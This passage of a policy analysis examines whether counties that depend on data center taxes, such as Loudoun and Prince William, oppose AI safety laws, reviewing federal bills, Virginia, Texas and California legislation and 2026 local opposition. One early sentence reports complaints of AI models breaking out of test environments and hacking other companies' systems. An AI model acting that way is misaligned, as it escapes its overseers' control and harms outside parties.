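None of the federal proposals was law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

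All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for these developers. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so local governments would have some time to prepare. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its rules would begin in July 2028, after Loudoun's next full budget year had ended. Companies might delay purchases until they saw the rules, or hurry to buy before a limit began. Hurried purchases would bring the county a windfall and then a drop in revenue, which it could easily mistake for the effect of the rule itself.

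### Rules that could protect revenue

A safety rule could also help a county's budget by preventing a disaster that would lead to much harsher rules. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany permanently shut eight of its 17 reactors within months, although the accident had happened in Japan. A serious AI disaster could similarly cost Loudoun revenue even if no server in the county had been involved.

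AI incidents have already added to the pressure for stronger laws. Beyer cited recent incidents as a reason for Congress to act quickly, and Jacobs complained of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems.

The county with $1 billion of yearly purchases would lose a total of $62.25 million from a one-year halt. The disclosure law in the earlier example would cost it $124,500 a year. If the law reduced the chance of such a halt by 0.2 percentage points a year, it would pay for itself in local tax revenue alone. Nobody knows whether a disclosure law would reduce the chance by that much, but the required reduction is small. A strict limit on computing power would have to prevent far larger losses for the county to break even.

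Sanders's moratorium would create another incentive because it would last only until protections were in place. If Congress passed it, the quickest way for Stafford County to get new data centers would be to support the safety laws that would end the freeze.

Rules on AI models are less likely to calm the existing opposition to data centers in places like Loudoun, because auditing a developer's safety framework wouldn't lower electric bills. Such rules could reduce opposition more in places where people object to data centers because they fear AI itself.

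Even a county that would benefit from a safety rule may not speak up for it. The benefit would be uncertain and shared with every other host community, so each could leave the lobbying to the others.

### When officials can't tell the rules apart

A county that depends on data center taxes has good reason to fear a ban on new chips or buildings, some reason to worry about limits on training, and almost no reason to oppose disclosure rules. The third premise is therefore weakest for the laws that states have passed. But officials may still oppose those laws if they mistakenly expect them to reduce revenue.

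Local officials could easily misjudge which rules in these bills would reduce revenue. A budget director who read that the FRONTIER Act applied above 10²⁶ operations could mistake that threshold for a limit on computing. The SAFE AI Act combines incident reporting, which would cost a county almost nothing, with a power to restrict what goes into developing models. An official who opposed the whole bill because of that power would also be opposing the incident reporting.

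The SAFE AI Act draft leaves the bounds to CAISI, so a county can't calculate from the text what those bounds would cost. A supervisor who has to balance a budget might reasonably plan for the strictest version the law allows.

Industry warnings can add to the confusion. Some in the industry objected to an early congressional draft because of its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner. Audits may well burden a developer, but that burden is far short of what would empty a data center. A county official who knows the assessment schedule well may know very little about AI audits, and may first hear about the bill from the companies that pay the tax.

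## Whether data center states have resisted AI laws

A county that wanted to stop a rule on AI models would have to persuade the state legislature or Congress. Virginia's counties have a lot of experience lobbying the legislature, because they need the state's permission even to set stricter environmental rules, as Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy's *2026 General Assembly* (2026) explains.

### How a county can influence state law

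Loudoun County's supervisors adopt a legislative program for each session, which guides the county's staff and contracted lobbyists in Richmond, the state capital, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *BOS presses Richmond for solutions as Session heads toward budget* (2026). Staff keep a separate list of data center bills and estimate how legislation would affect the county's budget, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Staff brief supervisors on state legislative updates*. They would almost certainly notice a bill to tax servers, but they might overlook one on AI models, since it need not mention data centers.

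This kind of lobbying can change a bill. In 2026 neighboring Fairfax County and other localities objected to the timetable in a bill on PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in treated sewage sludge. County staff worked with the sponsors to revise it, according to the county's *2026 General Assembly Final Report to the Board of Supervisors* (2026). Although this is the county's own account of its success, Loudoun's lobbyists could plausibly get an AI bill revised if it threatened the equipment tax.

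No county government is known to have opposed an AI safety rule to protect its data center revenue. The closest example is a business group, the Loudoun Chamber of Commerce. Its *2026 Policy Positions & Revision Summary* (2026) supports a national standard for AI and opposes separate state and local rules because of the uncertainty and compliance costs they would create. It also calls for a larger commercial tax base to lighten the burden on residential taxpayers, but doesn't connect this to its position on AI rules.

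Local groups did lobby when a bill threatened data centers directly. The Loudoun and Prince William chambers signed the Virginia Chamber of Commerce's *Business Community Letter to Conferees and Leadership* (2026), which opposed the state senate's plan to end the sales tax exemption. Loudoun's economic development director also defended the exemption. But the Loudoun County Democratic Committee wanted to end it, and called it "corporate welfare" in its *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*.

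The counties may therefore have said nothing publicly about AI rules only because no state has proposed one that would cost them much. A supervisor could also have complained privately to a legislator, which would leave no public record.

### What Virginia's HB 2094 required

Virginia's legislature passed a broad AI bill, HB 2094, in February 2025. The bill dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic harm, so it was not a safety rule like California's later law on advanced models. It is still a useful case because it would have placed new duties on AI companies in the country's leading data center state.

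The bill covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those intended to make, or be a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people. Examples include decisions on jobs, loans, housing, health care and parole. According to the text in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025):

- Developers had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by these systems. They also had to tell customers what each system was for, what its known limits were and how they had tested it.
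- Companies that used the systems had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact before first using it and before significant updates.
- The state attorney general would enforce the law.

HB 2094 posed little threat to data center revenue. It excluded data storage, databases and web hosting. It also regulated AI models rather than data centers, so developers couldn't have escaped it by moving their servers. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) listed only one cost, $425,475 a year for three more employees in the attorney general's office. It didn't forecast any loss of tax revenue, although such statements usually leave out speculative effects on investment.

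### How Loudoun's legislators voted

The House passed the bill 51 to 47 and the Senate passed an amended version 21 to 19. The House then accepted the Senate's version 52 to 46, according to Plural's *HB 2094* (2025). The roll calls in FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025) show that the votes followed party lines except for Baxter Ennis, a Republican who switched to yes on the last House vote.

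All six of Loudoun's Democratic legislators voted for the bill: Senators Russet Perry and Kannan Srinivasan, and Delegates Marty Martinez, Atoosa Reaser, David Reid and JJ Singh. If dependence on data center revenue had made legislators oppose the bill, these six should have been among the first to break with their party. Geary Higgins, a Republican delegate whose district included part of the county, voted against it, as nearly all Republicans did.

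Loudoun's Democrats could have defeated the bill in either chamber. It would have failed 19 to 21 in the Senate if the two senators had switched sides, and 48 to 50 in the House if the four delegates had switched on the final vote.

The bill's sponsor, Michelle Lopes Maldonado, came from the Prince William area, which also depends heavily on data centers. That spring, Prince William County's supervisors were raising the tax rate on computer equipment and expected the increase to bring in another $18 million from data centers, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025).

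These votes are good evidence that dependence doesn't make legislators oppose every AI law. They are weaker evidence of how the same legislators would vote on a limit on computing power, because HB 2094 would have cost their counties so little. Some legislators may also have expected the governor to veto it, which would have made a yes vote easier.

Loudoun's delegation also proposed restrictions on the industry itself. Many of its 2025 bills concerned data centers and power lines, but few survived the session, according to Atoosa Reaser's *54 bills from Loudoun delegation head to governor's desk* (2025). Perry, for example, wanted state regulators to examine how to protect other electricity customers from costs caused by data centers.

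### Why Youngkin vetoed it

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094 on March 24, 2025. He argued in *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) that the bill would harm job creation and new business investment and would be especially hard on startups without large legal departments. He also pointed to existing laws against discrimination. He did not mention data centers or tax revenue.

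Some of the bill's other opponents did mention data centers. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, warned in *Virginia Bill Could Cripple AI Innovation, Putting U.S. Behind China, Warns VIPP* (2025) that the industry could face "devastating consequences". It cited the 74,000 jobs that data centers support in Virginia but didn't estimate how many the bill would put at risk.

Adam Kovacevich, who leads the industry group Chamber of Progress, argued in *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (Cardinal News, 2025) that the bill might turn Virginia from "an AI hub into a ghost town". His group estimated that compliance would cost $290 million, plus more each time a company updated a model. If companies cut their server purchases in Loudoun by the full $290 million, the county would lose about $7.2 million in the first year at its current tax rate and assessment schedule,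 or 0.6 percent of the data center revenue it expected in fiscal 2026. The real loss would be far smaller, since most of the companies covered by the bill didn't buy servers there.

Opposition from Republicans and from business generally explains the veto better than data center revenue does. Nearly every Republican legislator had opposed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin to veto it because of its possible effects on smaller businesses, a concern that would apply in any state. By late March, similar bills had died or appeared dead in Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico and Vermont, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). Hawaii and Vermont had no data center revenue comparable to Virginia's.

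Consumer Reports also criticized HB 2094, but for having too many loopholes, so Youngkin could reject it without facing a united group of consumer advocates.

Youngkin's concern about jobs and investment fits Charles Lindblom's argument that officials favor business because they depend on its investment. But that argument applies to all kinds of companies. Nothing in the veto suggests that Youngkin was protecting the counties' equipment tax.

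### Congress refuses to ban state AI laws

Soon after the veto, the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into its 2025 budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, on a motion by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. According to the Cato Institute, she argued that the ban could let big technology companies exploit children and creators.

County governments lobbied against the proposed federal moratorium on state and local AI laws. Matthew Chase, executive director of the National Association of Counties (NACo), signed NASCIO's *AI Moratorium Senate Letter* (2025), which asked the Senate to drop the moratorium and reject any later attempt to override those laws. NACo's *Congress considers moratorium on state and local AI lawmaking* argued that counties needed to be able to work with their states on the safe use of AI.

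The association's position is some evidence that counties in general did not want to shield AI companies from regulation, but it doesn't show what Loudoun wanted. Most of the association's members collect little or nothing from data centers, and local governments usually object when Congress takes away their powers.

The Senate vote has a similar limitation. Only one senator voted to keep the ban, so at least one senator from every data center state voted to remove it. But the vote was on whether states could regulate AI, not how strictly, and a senator could support a state's right to regulate while wanting the state to use it sparingly. Removing the ban was also politically safer for senators from both parties because 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year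 AI Moratorium*.

Members of Congress from Virginia have not generally protected the industry either. Senator Mark Warner wrote a bill to keep AI companions away from children, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. Representative Don Beyer wrote the SAFE AI Act plan with two others. His district doesn't include Loudoun, but it is in Northern Virginia, where the economy is closely tied to data centers.

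### Virginia shelves its AI bills in 2026

After the ban failed, the Trump Administration tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. The order threatened to take away part of a state's federal broadband grants if its AI laws were "onerous." Virginia stood to lose more than $800 million, which it could use to bring cellular service to places without it, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026).

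Democrats controlled Virginia's legislature and governor's office in 2026, so if party alone had blocked AI regulation the year before, more of it should now have become law. Instead, the legislature rejected most AI bills or postponed them to 2027. Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, set three tests for them, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026):

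- They could not conflict with the state's consumer data law.
- They could not have a significant effect on the state budget.
- They could not put the broadband money at risk.

The committee postponed bills to restrict chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and a bill to make health insurers disclose how they use AI. Hayes had voted for HB 2094 the year before, although it was broader than any of these bills. The executive order was the most obvious change since then, but he also thought many of the new bills were premature and technically unsound.

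Some legislators doubted that the money was the real reason. Saddam Azlan Salim, the Democratic senator who sponsored the insurance bill, told VPM News in February that "concerns are real", but he later told Cardinal News that his colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" and that the state could have gone to court if it had lost the funds. Maldonado had hoped her chatbot bill would be safe because the order let states regulate child safety, but the White House then warned Utah about a bill on the same subject.

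Virginia's 2026 session shows that a government may hold back AI rules to protect its revenue, in this case federal money. Hayes publicly stated the amount at stake and made protecting it a condition for passing a bill. No Virginia legislator has publicly said that an AI bill should fail because it would reduce data center taxes. The postponed bills would also hardly have affected server purchases, whereas the federal administration had threatened to withhold a specific sum.

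A spokesperson for Governor Abigail Spanberger gave a second reason for caution, saying her office wanted AI legislation to fit her goal of making Virginia the top state for business. Youngkin had expressed much the same concern in his veto, so a Democratic governor may hesitate for economic reasons too.

Virginia's legislature did pass some milder measures. It voted unanimously for an AI safety advisory board and required its technology commission to study organizations that could independently check whether AI models are safe. The study was due by November 1, 2026, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills* (2026). The organizations resemble those that the July FRONTIER Act would license, so the study was the closest the state came to an AI safety rule that year.

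### Texas weakens an AI bill and passes a grid law

Texas began with a stricter AI bill than the one it passed. Republican Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced HB 1709 in December 2024. Like HB 2094, it was mainly about discrimination by high-risk systems. It would have required companies that used these systems to assess the systems' impact every year and after each major change. Meyer (2025) reported in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* that violations could have brought fines of up to $200,000 each.

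In March 2025 Capriglione dropped this bill and introduced a narrower one, mostly about state government's own use of AI. It became the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which protects companies from prosecution if they find a violation through their own review and follow a recognized risk management framework. The act also lets companies test AI products under looser rules.

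Free-market groups had campaigned against the original proposal before Capriglione introduced it. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, they warned that it would probably drive technology investment away and hurt small companies, but they didn't mention data centers or tax revenue. Their campaign may well have influenced him, but Republicans in other states were also turning against broad AI laws.

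The same legislature passed SB 6, a law on large electricity users that affected data centers much more directly. Fox News reported before the bill passed that it would add a six-month review to the existing wait for a grid connection, charge a $100,000 connection fee and require backup generators. The bill would also let the grid operator cut off power to data centers in an emergency.

Vance Ginn, an economist who had signed the letter against the AI bill, warned that SB 6 could push data centers out of Texas. Stargate, a $500 billion project backed by OpenAI and other companies, had planned its first ten data centers there. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick replied that the bill would help Stargate succeed. The bill's supporters said it would protect against blackouts like those of the 2021 winter storm, when millions of Texans lost power.

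The Texas legislature passed SB 6, which regulates data centers and can delay a project and add to its costs, while Capriglione dropped HB 1709, which would have regulated AI models. If legislators had mainly wanted to protect data center revenue, they should have worried more about SB 6. Voters' experience probably mattered more than the revenue, since Texas voters had been through a blackout but few could have named a harm from high-risk AI.

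Counties and school districts had more tax revenue at stake than the state did, but there is no sign that they led the opposition to either bill. Texas has kept approving data centers for its tax exemption, which suggests SB 6 did not drive the industry away, though more data centers might have come without the law.

### California regulates the companies that pay its taxes

California is a stronger test of whether a state will regulate an industry it depends on for revenue. The state gets most of its general revenue from personal income tax, much of it from highly paid technology workers, whose pay often includes company stock. It could lose a lot of revenue if AI developers cut jobs or their shares fell. Even so, in 2025 it passed SB 53, the first state law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

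The year before, though, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks. SB 53 followed "months of intense discussions" with AI companies, according to a Politico report quoted in UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. It mainly requires disclosure, so it adds little to developers' costs. California's reliance on the industry may therefore have affected how strict the law was, though it didn't stop the law from passing.

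The companies' lobbying could have had the same effect as tax dependence, and the two are hard to separate because the firms that lobby also employ the taxpayers. Newsom has vetoed other AI bills, including one to keep children away from certain chatbots, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). That bill would probably have cost the state very little tax revenue, so tax dependence is unlikely to explain all of his vetoes.

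California also differs from Loudoun because it has other sources of income and a huge market that developers don't want to leave. California shows that a state can regulate an industry it relies on, but a state with less bargaining power might behave differently.

### What the statistical studies measured

Researchers have compared AI legislation across all 50 states, which could in principle show whether data center revenue affects it. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers both the laws that states passed and the votes of individual legislators. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) examines where legislators introduce the most bills, and *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and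 colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to those bills. UC Davis has published preliminary results from a fourth analysis.

| Study | Bills | Method | Main factors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | 181 bills, 2018–2022 | Regression on state adoption and on over 1,700 individual votes | Party, ideology, income, unemployment, inflation, education |
| Denford and colleagues, January 2026 | 385 bills, through October 2025 | Comparison of combinations of state traits | Age, income, poverty, party |
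| Denford and colleagues, March 2026 | 386 bills, through October 2025 | Same | Income, poverty, workforce skills, business conditions, party |
| UC Davis | 1,116 bills, 2020–2025 | Preliminary analysis | Neighboring states, party control, features of the bills |

None of these studies reports a measure of data centers or the taxes they pay. They can show what else influences AI laws, and any test of whether tax dependence affects those laws would have to account for these other influences.

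Democratic legislators are more likely than Republicans to vote for AI bills that protect consumers. Parinandi and colleagues separated these bills from the rest, most of which promote AI as a source of economic growth. Their model predicted that a Democrat would vote for a consumer protection bill 99.8 percent of the time and a Republican 84 percent. They found no clear difference between the parties on the other bills. Both percentages are high partly because the study covered bills that reached a final vote, and leaders rarely hold one on a bill they expect to fail.

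The same study also found that states were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment was higher. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators didn't want to seem inattentive to jobs. Many of the laws in the study encouraged AI, so passing fewer of them didn't necessarily help the industry. The finding therefore isn't clear evidence that economic need makes states protect it.

The January Brookings study used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of traits shared by states with the same outcome. It found the most legislative activity on AI in younger, wealthier and more Democratic states, and it counted Virginia among the active states. Data centers therefore didn't stop Virginia's legislators from proposing AI laws, but a proposed law places no requirements on the industry unless it passes.

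The March study comes closest to answering this question. It found that AI bills often didn't pass in wealthy, Democratic-leaning states. Denford and colleagues speculated that powerful technology companies were lobbying legislators to slow the bills down, which is different from states depending on tax revenue. The study also counted bills still under consideration as not passed, so some of these states may just have been slow. States with stronger business communities had fewer bills fail outright, which fits poorly with the idea that industry always blocks them.

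According to the UC Davis results, Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI laws, 43 between them. Texas and Georgia are two of the country's main data center states, which seems to be evidence that such states don't resist AI laws. But the total counts a law that funds AI research the same as one that restricts a developer, and the results don't show how strict each state's laws were.

The UC Davis team also found that nearly 400 of about 1,500 bills in a widely used database had nothing to do with AI. Parinandi and colleagues took their bills from an earlier version of the same database, so some of theirs may have been irrelevant too.

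### A better test

A better test would compare legislators from the same party before and after data centers began paying tax in their districts. Rebecca Thorpe's study of prison districts compared similar legislators but didn't follow them as prisons opened. Parinandi and colleagues have already collected individual votes on AI bills, to which researchers would need to add local tax records.

Suppose researchers found the following support for AI safety bills among Democrats in one state. The numbers are invented.

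| Democratic legislators | Voted yes before | Voted yes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers opened in the district | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| No data centers opened | 92% | 90% | −2 points |

Support fell by 10 points in districts where data centers had opened and by 2 points where none had, so the data centers would account for at most 8 points of the fall. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that support would have changed by the same amount in both groups if no data centers had opened. Researchers can check that assumption by comparing the groups over several earlier years.

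The comparison would address two of the other explanations. All the legislators belong to one party, so party differences couldn't produce the result. A federal threat to withhold money would affect every legislator in the state, so it should lower support in both groups.

Lobbying is harder to rule out, because a data center brings a district both tax revenue and a company that might lobby. Researchers could compare places where the local government taxes the servers with places where it has waived the tax. Both would have the company, but only the first group would have much revenue to protect. If support for AI laws fell equally in both, lobbying or local jobs would be a more likely explanation than tax dependence.

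The choice of bills would matter just as much. Legislators who wanted to protect revenue would probably become less willing to support a limit on computing power but have little reason to change their minds about incident reporting. If they turned against both, they might have misunderstood the bills or become friendlier to business in general. Votes on an unrelated business regulation, such as a minimum wage increase, could help detect a general shift toward business.

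Researchers would also need to account for expected revenue, because a legislator might change position when a county approves a project, years before the project pays much tax. Officials in Stafford County, for example, are already planning around data centers that developers haven't built. The analysis should therefore use both the approval date and the date of the first large tax payment.

The biggest practical problem is that few districts depend heavily on data centers. If 20 legislators each cast one vote and 90 percent would normally vote yes, chance alone would typically move the result by about 7 points, so an 8-point drop would be weak evidence. Researchers would need to combine many votes from several states, though repeated votes by the same person on similar bills would add less information than votes by different people.

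Final votes also leave out much of what legislators do. Every Democrat who voted on HB 2094 supported it, so the roll call doesn't show whether Loudoun's legislators differed from the rest of their party. Virginia's committees set aside most of the 2026 bills before they reached a final vote in both chambers. A good study would include committee votes, amendments and sponsorship, where a legislator can weaken a bill without openly opposing it.

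Virginia legislators can take up the postponed bills in 2027, when the Texas legislature also meets. Recording legislators' positions and local tax revenue now would give researchers a baseline for places where data centers open next.

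## Why dependence has not ended local opposition

Voters and politicians across the United States turned against data centers in 2026, even in Loudoun County. This opposition is the strongest evidence against the second premise, that dependent governments protect the source of their revenue. The strength of this evidence depends on whether these places had data center revenue to lose and whether their restrictions threatened it.

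### The November ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Forty went against the industry, and the only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Four Ohio communities, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). That limit still allows a data center of the size typical in 2023, but not a large AI campus. Five other Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers completely.

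Such measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry, so opposition elsewhere could be weaker than the results imply. Polls suggest it isn't much weaker. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. In March, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area.

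### Few of these places had much to lose

Newsweek's map of the results doesn't show how much tax each place collects from data centers, but state tax law limits what some of them can collect. Illinois abolished its tax on business equipment in 1979, and Ohio phased out most of its own in the 2000s. The 28 communities that voted in those two states, more than two-thirds of the total, therefore can't collect the equipment tax that Loudoun relies on.

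Where servers are exempt from tax, local governments can still tax a data center's land and buildings or negotiate payments from its developer, but they collect far less. An Ohio town would need a great many data centers to depend on them as much as Loudoun County does.

The ballot results therefore show mainly that the prospect of revenue didn't persuade voters. They are much weaker evidence about places that already spend the money. Harwood, the one exception, is where the developer Applied Digital began building a $3 billion data center in 2025. One town can't establish a pattern, but Harwood's result is consistent with the idea that people defend an industry once it has arrived.

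Most of the local moratoriums are limited evidence that opposition persists despite dependence on data center taxes. American localities have proposed or adopted hundreds of them in two years, according to ServerNews. In Maryland, Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium in July, and Frederick and Baltimore counties adopted shorter pauses, as Venable reports. In Virginia, Chesapeake and Front Royal adopted similar measures. No published budget figures suggest that any of these places relies on data centers nearly as much as Loudoun does.

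Dover-Foxcroft, a conservative town in Maine, considered a six-month ban on data centers, although one was unlikely to be built there (O'Connor, 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*). The ban would have cost the town almost nothing, so the town's support for it doesn't show that people would give up revenue they already had.

### New York and Maine

New York became the first state to pause construction of large data centers. Its legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul instead announced her own one-year pause in July, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. The state will use the year to write guidelines that protect residents and the environment, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. New York doesn't let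 local governments tax business equipment, which left few of them with much data center revenue to lose.

Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026) reports that Maine's legislature backed a moratorium in April on data center projects over 20 megawatts while officials studied the effects on the electric grid and on communities. The moratorium could have been the first by any state, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

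The developer of a planned data center in Jay, a town whose paper mill closed in 2023, had asked local people for letters of support. *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* (O'Connor, 2026) cites emails obtained by the Bangor Daily News that show the developer wanted to give Mills "cover" for the veto.

Jay had no data center revenue yet, only the hope of a new industry, but a developer still used local support there against a statewide rule. The town had lost its mill, so the letter writers may well have wanted the project without any prompting. The emails also can't show that the letters changed Governor Mills's mind. The word "cover" suggests that the developer thought she needed a public justification more than persuasion.

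The dispute in Maine continued after the veto. In early December, a state panel recommended rules that would remove several incentives developers often seek, according to *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* (Shepherd, 2026).

### Governor Abbott changes his mind twice

In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stood with Google executives and called his state the "epicenter of AI development". Ten years earlier, he had signed the law that exempts large data centers from sales tax. By June 2026, he was asking the legislature to regulate them. *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down* (Martinez, 2026) describes this as striking in a state that prides itself on being good for business.

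Abbott wanted data centers to pay for their own grid connections, recycle their cooling water and file annual reports, according to The Real Deal's *Abbott targets data centers with surprise push for statewide regulations* (2026). He also wanted to end their sales tax exemption. At a campaign stop on June 30, he called for keeping AI data centers out of rural neighborhoods.

In August, Texas Governor Abbott paused approvals to power up large new data centers and asked for an audit of every project seeking a grid connection. President Trump called the policy a mistake, and Abbott defended it by citing the grid and the water supply, as Jones (2026) reported in *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause*. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency not to issue data center permits until the reviews were done. An automated system still issued some permits, and the agency then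 suspended 17 construction approvals and went back to paper applications.

Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted a longer moratorium. Ten days later his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and by November 16 the agency was processing permits again, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. The grid operator didn't plan to publish its findings until December 10. One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas power plant to serve a $24 billion SpaceX data center.

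Hinojosa had predicted for months that Abbott would lift the pause after the election, and her prediction was off by nine days. The timing suggests that he imposed it to appeal to voters, not because he had reconsidered the industry. His office gave a different reason, and the information gathering was nearly complete, with replies from 93 percent of the projects.

Texas shows that a governor may restrict the industry when voters demand it, but it isn't a good test of dependence because the state government had waived much of its own revenue from data centers. Texas counties, cities and school districts had far more to lose, but they either didn't try to stop Governor Abbott or failed.

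### What Loudoun restricted and what it allowed

Loudoun and Prince William are better tests, because both already depended on data center revenue when they voted on the following measures.

| Date | County | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Loudoun | End by-right approval for new data centers | 7–2 |
| March 2025 | Loudoun | Let pending applications keep the old rules | 5–4 |
| July 2026 | Prince William | Reject the Dulles South campus | Unanimous |
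| July 2026 | Loudoun | Have staff study a pause | 6–1 |
| September 2026 | Loudoun | Delay a proposal to stop 23 projects | Majority |
| September 2026 | Prince William | End automatic approval | Unanimous |
| November 2026 | Loudoun | Approve the Golden Substation | 6–3 |
| November 2026 | Loudoun | Pause new applications for a year | 7–1, one abstention |

Loudoun's board was strictest with the projects that were furthest from paying tax. When it ended by-right approval of data centers in 2025, it let developers with pending applications keep the old rules if their buildings were more than 500 feet from homes. At the time, the county had 46 million square feet of data centers under construction or with building permits, and room for another 61.5 million, according to Datacenter Dynamics.

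In September 2026 the board considered no longer letting 23 projects follow the old rules, which would have stopped the projects. It delayed the vote, as Fitzgerald and Yurrita (2026) reported in *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*. The November pause applies to new applications, so it doesn't affect companies that already have permits. Revenue from data centers can therefore keep growing for years while the county refuses to consider new ones.

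That is what a county would do if it wanted to calm its residents without hurting its budget. Legal risk could also explain it. Leo Rogers, the county attorney, told the board in July that moratoriums are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, such as a water crisis, and that a pause probably couldn't apply to projects that county staff approve. Stopping projects that already had rights under the old rules would have been even riskier. The board adopted the pause despite his advice and the industry's warning of lawsuits, which suggests it was willing to upset the industry at least somewhat.

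The pause also covers substations, which connect data centers to the grid. When the board adopted it, developers and utilities had 33 applications pending, 20 of which included a data center. Twelve days earlier, the board had approved a new substation in Sterling after Dominion Energy agreed to bring grid power to a nearby Vantage data center about 12 years sooner than planned, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026).

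Vantage had been running gas turbines there around the clock, and neighbors had complained for months of a constant high-pitched noise. Under the deal, the turbines should be gone in about two years. The vote therefore helped both the data center and its neighbors, although the three supervisors who opposed it thought Dominion hadn't dealt with their concerns.

Amazon gave up a larger project in Loudoun in October. It had planned data centers on a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, and residents and elected officials had fought the plan, according to Alnwick (2026), in *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*. The officials did not give way, even though the county needs the revenue.

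The county's dependence on data center revenue has given supervisors reasons both to protect the industry and to limit it. Planetizen reports that Kristen Umstattd thanked the industry from the dais in 2025 for "the $1 billion in revenue". She said it paid for schools and for raises for police officers and firefighters. She and Caleb Kershner cast the two votes against ending by-right approval. Juli Briskman, who proposed the pause, says the same revenue has provided millions of dollars for housing and a $16 million crisis center. But she told States Newsroom that residents "aren't seeing a balance" between the revenue and the harm, and that the county should diversify its economy.

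### Prince William turns down a fortune

Prince William County changed course more sharply. In August 2025, a judge blocked its Digital Gateway, planned as one of the world's largest data center campuses, and the county intended to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative*. Less than a year later, the county board unanimously rejected the Dulles South Innovation Center, a campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

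*Data Centers Blocked in Prince William + Stafford Tax Warning* (Potomac Local News, 2026) reports that the developer had proposed 43 million square feet of data centers there, nearly as much as Loudoun had under construction or permitted in March 2025. At Loudoun's assessed value per square foot, the buildings would have been worth about $37 billion. At Prince William's current real estate tax rate, the owners would have paid about $319 million a year, not counting any tax on servers. The county expects about $550 million from all its data centers this fiscal year.

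A campus that size would take many years to build, and the developer might never have finished it. The county could also expect other projects to keep its revenue growing. Still, no supervisor voted for the campus, and that vote is probably the best single piece of evidence that a dependent county can turn away revenue.

In September the board also voted unanimously to end automatic approvals, as Lewis reported in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*. Some residents still wanted a 12-month pause like the one Loudoun was considering, and in October they rallied for it at a data center campus in Gainesville, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville residents seek 12-month data center pause* (2026).

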